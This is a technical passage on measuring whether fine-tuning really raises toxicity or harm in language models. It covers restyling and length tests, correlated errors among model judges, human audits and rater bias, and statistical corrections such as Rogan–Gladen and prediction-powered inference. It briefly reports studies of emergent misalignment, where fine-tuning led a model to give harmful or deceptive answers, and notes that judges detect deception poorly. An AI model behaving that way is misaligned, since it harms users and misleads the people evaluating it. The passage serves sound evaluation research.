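Matching answers by length can also show that an improvement is partly real. Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2 models before and after direct preference optimization, which lengthened their answers by about 40%. The 7-billion-parameter model's win rate rose by 4.7 points against the usual baseline and by 3.2 against the length-matched one. The 70-billion-parameter model's win rate rose by 8.3 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained at similar lengths. The exact share is uncertain because the matched baseline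 contains different answers, which may be easier or harder to beat.

### What a second scorer adds

A second scorer helps only if its errors differ from the original scorer's. Habibi and colleagues scored 5 million US political tweets with several systems. Perspective's scores correlated at 0.85 with Detoxify's and at 0.72 with those from OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

These figures do not show how often the systems make the same mistakes, because two accurate scorers would agree even if their errors were unrelated. Suppose that real toxicity accounts for a share v of the variance in each score and that the rest is error. If the errors are unrelated to real toxicity, then

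correlation between scores = v + (1 − v) × correlation between errors

A correlation of 0.85 could come from two accurate scorers (v = 0.85) with independent errors. It could also come from two poor scorers (v = 0.5) whose errors correlate at 0.7. At v = 0.5, the correlation of 0.72 for OpenAI's system implies an error correlation of 0.44. This lower figure may also reflect a different definition of harm. OpenAI's system gives no overall toxicity score, so Habibi and colleagues used the highest of its category scores. Tweets also differ from model outputs in length and style.

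Perspective and Detoxify are likely to share errors. Detoxify's page on PyPI, a public index of Python software, lists Wikipedia comments as the data source for the original model, Civil Comments for the "unbiased" one and both for the multilingual one. Jigsaw's early classifier was also trained on Wikipedia comments, from which it learned the false link between "gay" and toxicity described earlier. If fine-tuning makes a model mention gay people more often, both Perspective and Detoxify scores could rise because of this false link.

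Researchers have measured the correlation between errors directly for language-model judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 on a general benchmark and 0.60 on a safety dataset. The number of independent judges that would give the same amount of information is roughly

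n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. By this measure, the three judges are worth about 1.4 independent ones on either dataset.

Using a judge from another model family usually helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product labels for online shops, found average error correlations of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. But judges from different families can still be wrong when they all agree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the more than 99.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

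Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models overlapped much less with those of smaller open models, with an average correlation of 0.07 on the general benchmark. The smaller models were also much less accurate, at about 66% compared with 92% for the three leading judges, so a more independent scorer can be less reliable.

Judges whose errors have a low overall correlation can still share a reaction to style, such as most safety judges' preference for apologies. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose using only the judges' scores to separate quality from shared influences such as verbosity. By default, they assume that quality is the strongest shared influence. That could be false if fine-tuning changed the style more than the content.

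Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that, without extra information or assumptions, judges' scores cannot show which of the influences they share is quality. If several judges give a group of outputs high toxicity scores, the outputs may be abusive or may just be written in slang. Restyling provides the missing information, because a change in score between two versions with the same content must come from style or noise. When Shin and Sala used such pairs to reduce the influence of style-sensitive judges, accuracy on yes-or-no and preference tasks averaged 2.2 points higher than with the best existing method for each dataset. They warn that it is hard to guarantee that a rewrite preserves the property under test.

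The evaluator should therefore run the restyling test on the second scorer too. The best choice is one whose scores change little with the style in question but that still detects known examples of the harm. A scorer that misses the harm will also show no gap, which can look like evidence of an artifact.

### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented. A company fine-tunes a chatbot on informal forum posts, then gives the tuned and reference models the same 2,000 prompts. The average toxicity score is 0.10 for the reference model and 0.18 for the tuned model, and the average answer grows from 60 words to 110.

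The evaluator rewrites every output into the other model's style and back, then scores all the rewritten versions. Each average below has a margin of error of about 0.005.

| Source of the content | Reference model's style | Tuned model's style |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Tuned model | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The tuned model's style adds 0.04 to the score of either model's content, and its content adds 0.03 in either style. The twice-rewritten outputs score 0.10 and 0.17, almost the same as the originals, and style accounts for just over half of the 0.07 gap between them. A sample of the rewrites shows no consistent change in meaning.

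In a regression that includes length, the extra 50 words account for 0.01 of the original 0.08 gap. Comparing only outputs of 60 to 100 words gives a gap of 0.07. Length is therefore a minor cause, and most of the style effect must come from something else, probably slang and swearing.

The evaluator's second scorer is a guard model with a policy against abuse aimed at people. It detects most of a set of known abusive answers, and restyling changes its flagged rate by only 0.1 percentage points. It flags 40 of the reference model's outputs (2.0%) and 70 of the tuned model's (3.5%), an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

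Style inflated the measured rise, but the tuned model probably also writes more abuse. The 0.03 attributed to content could still include scoring errors, such as higher scores for text that mentions group names, so the size of the real increase is uncertain without human labels.

### Which results point to which verdict

Other results would have led to a different verdict.

| Verdict | Restyling | Equal length | Second scorer |
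|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | The gap disappears when both models' content has the same style | The gap disappears if length is the cause, and the extra text is harmless | Finds no gap, although it detects known examples of the harm |
| Real change | The gap is about the same in either style | The gap remains, or the extra text contains the harm | Finds a similar gap and reacts little to the style |
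| Mixture | The gap shrinks but stays clearly above zero | The gap may shrink, depending on the role of length | Finds a gap, often a smaller one |
| Undecided | The rewrites change the meaning, or the margin of error includes both no gap and the full gap | The two models' lengths barely overlap | Reacts to the same style, or flags too few outputs |

If the difference in the worked case had been an artifact, both models' content would have scored about 0.10 in the reference style and about 0.17 in the tuned style. If the change had been real, the reference model's content would have scored about 0.10 and the tuned model's about 0.17 in either style. If the tests disagree, the evaluator should first check whether the scorers define toxicity differently. A classifier that counts swearing and a guard model that counts only abuse of people can score the same outputs differently, and both scores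 can be correct under their own definitions.

These tests are also useful when the original scores show no gap, because a change of style can hide a real rise. Scoring both models' content in the same style would reveal it.

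## What do human audits find, and how far can they be trusted?

In a human audit, people label a sample of outputs to check the scorer. Audits suggest that a large change in a model's average toxicity score usually reflects a real change in toxicity, but that many of the individual outputs a scorer flags are harmless. Audits also contain errors, because raters disagree, are influenced by their beliefs, and may themselves react to style.

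### An early audit of detoxified models

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared Perspective's scores with human ratings for a 1.4-billion-parameter DeepMind model and several less toxic versions of it. The model is now old, but the design is still useful because the same pool of raters judged a reference model and altered versions of it. The researchers used three methods, alone and in combination:

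- Training-data filtering removes documents that Perspective scores above a threshold, then trains the model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, kept only 22% of the documents.
- Output filtering generates up to four continuations and returns the first that a second classifier scores below 0.01. If none does, it returns the one with the lowest score.
- Steering adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, pushing it towards text that a small toxicity classifier scores as harmless.

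None of these methods is ordinary fine-tuning, but each changes a model's outputs, so the same question about the scores applies. On non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the standard model had a toxicity probability of 44% over 25 continuations. The three methods together reduced this to 1%. With scores so low, the researchers doubted that further reductions would mean much, so they turned to human raters.

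The researchers prepared 300 continuations from each version of the model, each up to 100 tokens long and trimmed to its last complete sentence. At least three raters, from a pool of 49, labelled each continuation very toxic, toxic, not toxic or not sure. The researchers discarded the "not sure" labels and calculated the share of the remaining labels that were toxic or very toxic.

A random sample would have contained very few high-scoring texts, so the researchers took 15% of each sample from texts that scored at least 0.75, 15% from those between 0.5 and 0.75, and 35% from each of the two lower quarters of the scale. They weighted the ratings to undo this oversampling. For example, if texts scoring at least 0.75 are 1% of a model's outputs but 15% of its sample, each one gets a fifteenth of the weight it would have in a plain average.

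### Averages agreed, but high scores misled

When one version of the model had a lower average Perspective score than another, people usually rated it less toxic on average too, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But the raters followed a slightly adapted version of Perspective's own labelling instructions, which limits what this agreement shows. Hartmann and colleagues point out that agreement with labels from the same scheme shows only that a classifier reproduces the scheme, not that the scheme captures toxicity well.

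However, among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than the scores suggested, and the gap grew as the detoxification became stronger. After the strongest methods, most of these high-scoring outputs were false positives.

Many false positives mentioned social groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's continuations that scored above 0.5, but in 30.2% of those from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. When one of the researchers read 50 such continuations, 34% were toxic, 32% were false positives and 34% were unclear.

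This could occur even if Perspective's error rates had not changed. Suppose a classifier has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity on every model. If 5% of a model's outputs are toxic, 81% of the outputs it flags are truly toxic. If detoxification lowers the toxic share to 0.5%, that figure falls to 29%, because there are far fewer toxic outputs to flag while the number of false alarms barely changes.

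The share of flagged outputs containing the word "gay" may have risen for a similar reason. If the number of these outputs stayed the same while the total number of flagged outputs fell to about a seventh, the share would rise from 4.1% to about 30% without the model mentioning gay people more often.

The correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings was 0.49 for the standard model. It fell to 0.30 for the model with the strictest training filter but rose to 0.59 with steering alone. To find out whether a classifier has become less accurate on a tuned model, an evaluator needs human labels for harmless outputs from both the original and tuned models, not just for high-scoring outputs.

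### A dialect gap that people did not confirm

Welbl and colleagues also prompted the models with tweets in African American English (AAE) and white-aligned English. The table compares Perspective's toxicity probability with the average human rating of 100 continuations for each model-dialect pair.

| Model | Perspective, AAE prompts | Perspective, white-aligned prompts | People, AAE prompts | People, white-aligned prompts |
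|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The researchers concluded that people found similar toxicity in both dialects, contrary to the automatic scores. However, Perspective's figure of 0.72 is not directly comparable with the human figure of 0.11. Perspective's figure counts a prompt if any of its continuations scores as toxic, while the human figure is an average over single continuations. The gap therefore does not mean that Perspective overstated toxicity nearly sevenfold.

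If every prompt in a dialect carried the same risk, toxicity probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 over 25 continuations would mean that 5.0% and 3.5% of individual continuations scored as toxic, a gap of only 1.5 percentage points. The human ratings for the standard model have standard errors of 0.04 and 0.02, so the difference between them has a margin of error of about 9 points. The audit was probably too small to confirm or refute the gap in Perspective scores. The larger studies of tweets described earlier are better evidence that toxicity classifiers over-score AAE.

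### What rater agreement allows

The raters often disagreed. Welbl and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. It was 0.49 for the standard model's outputs and 0.48 for all outputs combined, so raters disagreed about half as often as chance would predict. For example, if raters used only two labels and 20% of the labels were "toxic", two raters would disagree by chance on 32% of outputs. With an alpha of 0.49, they would disagree on about 16%.

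One person's label is therefore weak evidence about one output. An average of several labels is better. If raters' errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing gives the reliability of a three-person average as

3 × 0.49 / (1 + 2 × 0.49) = 0.74

Random disagreements between raters largely cancel out over hundreds of outputs, so an audit with an alpha of 0.49 can still support a claim about the average difference between two models. But errors that raters share remain in the average. If most raters mistake slang for rudeness, a tuned model that uses slang will look more toxic, and the raters' agreement will make the result seem more reliable than it is.

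An automated scorer can also be judged by comparing how well it agrees with people to how well people agree with each other. Many studies measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters checked each response for one named fault. Kappa was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the language-model judge, so the judge agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

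Agreement is lower when the categories are vaguer. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether models held their position or gave in when challenged. On 30 shared items, kappa was 0.395 between people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the judge. The paper attributes most errors to ambiguous labels rather than a systematic failure of the judge. Similar kappas don't rule out a systematic failure, because the judge could disagree with people no more often than they disagree with each other and still always err in favour of the same model.

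### Audits of judges on fine-tuned models

Several recent audits concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. In the original demonstration, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned only on insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect with two judges, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini. To choose them, the researchers collected human labels for 425 responses from models tuned on 27 datasets. They deliberately included many difficult cases, such as refusals, barely coherent answers and responses on which earlier judges had disagreed. The table gives each judge's kappa with the human labels.

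| Responses | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Sample as drawn | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Reweighted to match the full set of outputs | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Abusive or toxic content only | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Hallucination only | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Deception only | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Both judges recognised hallucination much better than deception, although they had reference answers for both. The figures for single behaviours come from only about 22 responses each, and the reweighted figures carry about as much information as 35 equally weighted responses, so all of them are rough.

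The two judges agreed with each other more closely than with people, with a kappa of 0.80 across the benchmark, and ranked its eight models in the same order, but this does not make up for their weaker agreement with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 judges in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% of the level between people. Most of that gap closed on the one criterion with a verifiable answer.

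*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) checked its main judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having GPT-4.1-mini score 100 completions, 51 from models tuned on insecure code and 49 from models tuned on secure code. A second model judge cannot replace a human audit, but a similar split between the two kinds of training would also suit a human audit.

Human labels matter most when the measured effect is small. *Position* (2026) tuned a model on harmless aesthetic preferences, and a GPT-4o mini judge then rated 54 of the model's 918 coherent answers as misaligned. A judge with 94% specificity would flag about that many even if every answer were harmless. One person could check for such false positives by reading all 54 answers in an afternoon.

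Pooled agreement figures can't show whether a judge is less accurate on some models than on others, so an audit should also report accuracy for each model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) does this for 1,200 responses from 15 models. Three of these are versions of OLMo-2 1B, a small model from the research institute Ai2, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and at the end of training. The researchers had predicted that the judge, WildGuard, would be at least 90% accurate, but its accuracy was 78.2% on the model where it did worst. The intervals for different models overlapped and the researchers did not test the differences, so the results don't establish that accuracy varied between models.

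Most of WildGuard's errors on harmful requests designed to evade safeguards were false positives. For twelve of the models, it flagged at least 90% of the replies that the raters judged harmful, but they judged only 58% to 60% of all the replies it flagged to be harmful. Its scores therefore make all twelve models look more harmful than they were.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found errors in the opposite direction. Two authors labelled 200 responses without knowing which training method had produced them. The GPT-4o-mini judge agreed with them on 93%, but 13 of its 14 errors were unsafe responses it had called safe. The paper argues that such errors make its improvement over standard DPO look smaller than it is, because standard DPO produces more unsafe responses for the judge to miss.

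That holds only if the judge misses the same share of unsafe responses from both methods. Suppose both produce 20% unsafe responses, but the judge catches 90% of them for standard DPO and 60% for the new method. The measured rates would be 18% and 12%, so the new method would appear safer even though it isn't. Reporting the 13 misses separately for each method would help test this assumption.

### Choosing which outputs people label

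An audit that compares a tuned model with its reference model needs flagged and unflagged outputs from each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels and found that judges' accuracy depended on which model wrote the output. But people labelled only outputs that one judge had flagged, so the audit could not show how many harmful outputs that judge had missed.

Raters have to read many unflagged outputs to estimate how many are harmful, because harm among them is rare. For Llama-3.1-8B in the Dolly experiment, raters could read all the flagged outputs (99 of 2,400 before fine-tuning and 174 after) plus 300 random unflagged ones from each model. If they found nothing toxic among the 300 from one model, up to 1% of that model's unflagged outputs could still be toxic. That would be about 23 missed outputs, enough to affect a comparison between 99 and 174 flagged ones.

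Oversampling flagged outputs also inflates a scorer's apparent sensitivity. The DPO audit sampled 100 responses that the judge had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. The judge had flagged 99 of the 112 truly unsafe responses in this sample, a sensitivity of 88%. But if it flagged only 10% of a model's full output, with the same error rates in each group, its sensitivity would be 46%, because the group it called safe would be nine times as large as the flagged group and 13% of it would be unsafe.

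An evaluator who uses human labels to improve a judge's instructions needs new labels to test the result. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) adjusted its judge instructions on 540 labelled examples, then tested two judges on 108 others. Agreement with people stayed at 0.71 for Kimi but fell from 0.555 to 0.350 for DeepSeek, the model used while adjusting the instructions.

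### What raters need to see

Raters should not know which model wrote a text or what score it received. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. A rater who expects fine-tuning to weaken safety may therefore look harder for faults in the tuned model's answers.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of misbehaviour caused by harmful examples in the prompt, hid this information from its two annotators by giving them only an anonymous identifier, the question and the answer. They disagreed on 1.9% of 320 answers, and a third rater settled those disagreements. The judge had 85.1% sensitivity and 98.9% specificity against these labels.

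Removing names does not fully conceal a model with a distinctive style. If every chatty answer comes from the tuned model, raters may soon recognise it. Randomising the order of outputs and not telling raters the study's hypothesis reduces the risk, but only restyling the outputs would remove the cue.

Raters also need to see the full answer and its prompt. Welbl and colleagues included the sentence "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses" in their instructions to raters. The model's contribution might be only "in nice houses", which is harmless alone but toxic as the end of that sentence. They found that human ratings and Perspective scores for toxic prompts matched poorly when continuations were under 50 words.

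A written definition should separate style from content. Welbl and colleagues had raters mark profanity, insults, threats and negativity about social groups as separate categories before rating overall toxicity. If fine-tuning makes a model swear more without attacking anyone, only the profanity count will rise. For honesty, raters could first use a reference answer to mark whether the central claim is true, and then mark how confident the wording is.

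Even with detailed instructions, the raters were unsure whether toxicity included neutral reports about war or crime, quotations of abuse, sarcasm, rudeness towards Nazis or educational text about sex. A short trial on outputs from both models before the main audit would reveal such cases, so that the definition can cover them.

Paired examples can illustrate the difference between manner and content. Sabadin and colleagues quote a pair from HateCheck: "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights." Raters who label both as toxic are reacting to the word "queer."

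Audits are more useful when they also record why a rater chose a label. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a Claude Opus 4.5 judge's scores correlated strongly (0.84) with those of 50 people. But when asked which specific faults they had found, the judge and the people barely agreed (F1 of 0.11, where 1 means identical selections). A judge can match people's overall scores for different reasons, and the match may then fail when fine-tuning changes the style.

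### Raters' beliefs and knowledge of dialect

The choice of raters can change the result. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people in the United States rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Those with more traditional values rated harmless swearing as more offensive (0.25). So if fine-tuning makes a model swear more, more traditional raters will tend to report a larger rise in toxicity.

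The effects on African American English (AAE) were smaller. In the first study, Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE posts. In a second study, in which six people rated each of 571 posts, conservative raters found AAE posts more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. Recruiting raters by race alone may therefore not solve the problem. The researchers suggest including people who speak the dialect or understand that its typical words are not inherently toxic.

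Another approach is dialect priming, or telling raters what dialect a text is probably in. In their earlier study of hate-speech data, Sap and colleagues tested this on 1,351 tweets, with five raters per tweet in each condition. Raters judged whether each tweet could offend anyone, scored 0 for no, 0.5 for maybe and 1 for yes. The average score for AAE tweets was 0.55 without priming. It fell to 0.44 when raters learned the likely dialect, and also when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race.

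Priming had less effect on whether raters were offended themselves. Only the version about race significantly lowered the average, from 0.33 to 0.25. The study cannot show that the primed labels were more accurate. About 75% of the raters were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that priming can reinforce raters' biases instead of reducing them.

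Whether priming suits text written by a model is also debatable. Welbl and colleagues decided against it, arguing that a language model has no identity and so should not use reclaimed slurs, even if members of a group can safely use them among themselves. They accepted that this would be wrong for some applications. Their argument does not cover ordinary AAE grammar or spelling, which raters can also mistake for rudeness.

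Priming can itself create a differential error when two models are compared. If only the tuned model writes in AAE, a notice attached to each AAE text will lower only that model's ratings. Giving every rater the same explanation of the dialect at the start treats both models' outputs the same, though it may work less well than a reminder beside each text.

### When people share the scorer's preferences

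Raters may also favour long or confident answers. In the study by Saito and colleagues, people favoured long ones. Such a preference is legitimate when raters are judging helpfulness but an error when they are judging truth. Auditors who ask only "Which is better?" cannot tell whether the preference is legitimate or an error.

The restyling test already used for scorers can also measure how style affects raters. The evaluator includes two versions of some outputs in the sample, with the same content but different styles, and has different raters label each version. If the hedged version of an answer gets lower marks for truth, the raters share the judge's bias, and their labels cannot correct it. Hedges barely affected the EMBER annotators, which suggests that asking a clear question about correctness limits this problem.

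### When disagreement is real

Raters sometimes disagree because people really do respond differently to a text, and a majority vote can hide or exaggerate that difference. Suppose 40% of raters find each of the reference model's jokes offensive and 60% find each of the tuned model's jokes offensive. With enough raters, a majority vote would label none of the reference model's jokes toxic and all of the tuned model's. The average rating would correctly show a rise of 20 percentage points.

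*Annotators with Attitudes* recommends reporting raters' backgrounds and attitudes and modelling the spread of their ratings. If one group of raters finds a tuned model more toxic and another does not, reporting both results is more informative than reporting a single average, which depends on how many raters came from each group.

### The burden on raters

Reading abusive text can harm the people who label it. Welbl and colleagues surveyed their raters repeatedly and used each person's most negative answer. About 30% said the task affected their well-being much more than similar work without toxic language, and another 32% said it affected them a bit more.

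The researchers paid raters by time, let them switch to other tasks or leave the project, and gave them access to support. They also capped texts scoring above 0.5 at 30% of the sample. That cap reduces raters' exposure to abuse but leaves fewer high-scoring texts for measuring how often a high score is wrong. An audit can recover some of the lost precision by using more raters, each reading fewer texts.

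## How can human labels correct a measured change?

If people label some of each model's outputs, an evaluator can estimate how often the scorer errs on that model and use those error rates to correct the flagged rate. The corrected rate is less biased than the raw one but usually much less precise, because it depends on a few hundred labels instead of thousands of scores.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

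Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for disease screening. It starts from the flagged-rate identity, rearranged so that the true rate p appears only once:

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Subtracting the first term and dividing by the bracket gives

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the flags that the scorer would produce even if nothing were toxic. The denominator is Youden's J, the factor by which the scorer's errors shrink real differences, so dividing by it restores their size. For a scorer with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a flagged rate of 8.75% becomes (0.0875 - 0.05) / 0.75, or 5%. If J is zero, no formula can recover the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies the same correction to the failure rates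 of language models.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's sensitivity of 94.1% and specificity of 96.9% lowers the rate to 2.4%. But the standard error of the corrected rate is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the rate, mainly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

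### An audit of 2,400 outputs per model

The numbers in this example are invented, but the flagged rates resemble those of Llama-3.1-8B in the Dolly experiment. Raters label every flagged output from both models and 300 randomly chosen unflagged outputs from each.

| | Reference model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged outputs | 98 (4.1%) | 175 (7.3%) |
| Flagged outputs confirmed as toxic | 38 | 38 |
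| Unflagged outputs | 2,302 | 2,225 |
| Toxic outputs among 300 unflagged | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated toxic outputs missed | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Estimated sensitivity | 83.2% | 83.7% |
| Estimated specificity | 97.5% | 94.2% |
| Corrected toxic rate | 1.9% | 1.9% |

One toxic output in 300 suggests about 7.7 among the reference model's 2,302 unflagged outputs, so the classifier caught 38 of roughly 45.7. It wrongly flagged 60 of the 2,354 harmless ones. For the tuned model, it wrongly flagged 137. The correction gives

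reference: (0.0408 + 0.9745 − 1) / (0.8320 + 0.9745 − 1) = 1.9%

tuned: (0.0729 + 0.9418 − 1) / (0.8367 + 0.9418 − 1) = 1.9%

The measured rise of 3.2 points disappears because it consisted of false alarms. With this design, the formula is equivalent to adding the confirmed outputs to the estimated misses and dividing by 2,400.

The count of confirmed outputs is complete, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the single miss in each sample. Each miss represents more than seven outputs, so one more or one fewer would change a model's rate by about 0.3 percentage points. If the raters had found no misses for the reference model and two for the tuned model, the corrected rates would have been 1.6% and 2.2%.

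A confidence interval based on the normal distribution is unreliable with so few misses. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly because it uses that approximation. An exact 95% interval for one miss in 300 corresponds to between 1 and about 40 missed outputs per model, so either model's true rate could lie between 1.6% and about 3.3%.

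That is still precise enough to reject the classifier's result. For a rise of 3.2 points to be real, the classifier would have to have missed about 77 more toxic outputs from the tuned model than from the reference model, and a random sample of 300 would then contain about ten of them. A rise of one point is harder to exclude. If the classifier had missed 4 toxic outputs from the reference model and 28 from the tuned model, the tuned model's sample would still have about a 9% chance of containing at most one of those 28.

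### Why each model needs its own error rates

If the evaluator had labelled only the reference model's outputs and used the error rates estimated from them for both models, the tuned model's corrected rate would be 5.9%. The corrected rise would be 4.0 points, which is larger than the raw rise. Using the same error rates for both models divides the measured difference by J, so it magnifies an artifact along with any real change.

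Fiedler found this failure in real data. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Its raw verdicts showed Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

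Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the judge was so weak that the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Sharing error rates can also mislead when the models have similar values of J. On mathematics, the difference in J between the models was compatible with zero, and their true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero.

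A published accuracy figure is an even poorer substitute. An accuracy of 95% on a half-toxic benchmark could mean 91% sensitivity and 99% specificity, or the reverse. For the tuned model in the audit, the first pair gives a corrected rate of 7.0% and the second gives −1.9%. As Edwards and colleagues explain, an impossible value such as a negative rate means the error rates do not fit the data, but wrong error rates can also give a plausible value.

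A judge can be highly accurate on each model and still mismeasure the difference between them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge that is correct a share r of the time can bias a model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. If the judge is correct 97% of the time on both models, scoring errors alone could create a six-point difference.

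### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction skips sensitivity and specificity and estimates the scorer's average error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its name, although survey statisticians already used the same formula as the "difference estimator":

corrected rate = scorer's average over all outputs + average of (human label − scorer's verdict) over the labelled sample

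Here 1 means toxic and 0 means harmless. If the scorer overstates the toxic rate by five points, the human label minus the scorer's score will average about −5 points in a random labelled sample, and adding that average to the scorer's rate cancels the error. The method also works when the scorer gives continuous scores.

The result is valid however bad the scorer is, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under study. If some outputs were more likely to be selected, the evaluator has to weight the labels to compensate. In the audit above, raters labelled 398 of the reference model's outputs, and the gaps add up to −59 (60 false alarms and one miss). The unweighted average is −14.8 points, which would give an impossible toxic rate of −10.7%. Counting each unflagged label 7.7 times and dividing the total by 2,400 gives a gap of −2.2 points and a corrected rate of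 1.9%, the same as before.

A common variant, PPI++, multiplies the scorer's contribution by a weight estimated from the labelled data. A weight of 0 removes that contribution, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPI++ with Rogan–Gladen on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and Rogan–Gladen's division by J widens the intervals most when J is small.

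Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen, unlike prediction-powered inference, remains unbiased when the labelled set has a different share of toxic texts from the test set, as long as the scorer's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both. But they warn that response length and style can break that condition, and suggest estimating error rates separately for, say, short and long responses. Since fine-tuning often changes length and style, it is usually safer to label new outputs from both models and use prediction-powered inference.

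Whichever method they use, evaluators need an interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the labels and the test outputs. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 test outputs and 200 labelled ones, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. Fiedler recommends reporting the number of labels, whether the models share them, and each model's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.

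### How many labels a scorer can save

Combining human labels with a scorer's verdicts achieves the same precision with fewer labels than using labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for when scored outputs greatly outnumber labelled ones. The share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the scorer's verdicts and the human labels, so a correlation of 0.7 saves about half the labels.

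For a yes-or-no scorer, sensitivity, specificity and the true rate determine the correlation. In the audit example, using the classifier would reduce the number of randomly sampled labels needed by about 31% for the reference model but only 17% for the tuned model. The classifier's sensitivity is almost the same on both models, so the difference comes from its extra false alarms on the tuned model.

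Dorner and colleagues prove that if a scorer is right no more often than the model it grades, no unbiased method based on random labelling can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For toxicity, the model's accuracy is its share of harmless outputs. The reference model's outputs are harmless 98.1% of the time, and the classifier is right about 97.2% of its outputs, so the limit applies even though the classifier is fairly accurate. In their experiments on two benchmarks, savings exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

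Sometimes using the scorer makes the estimate worse than using the labels alone. PPI++ uses the labels both to estimate the true rate and to decide how much weight to give the scorer. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data and n labels, PPI++ beats labels alone only if the correlation between scores and labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.2 for 27 labels. The paper also finds that the usual confidence intervals tend to be too narrow, because the same labels serve both purposes. Choosing the weight on one half of the labels and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves, avoids this problem.

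The Rogan–Gladen correction can also give a less precise estimate than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one based only on the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

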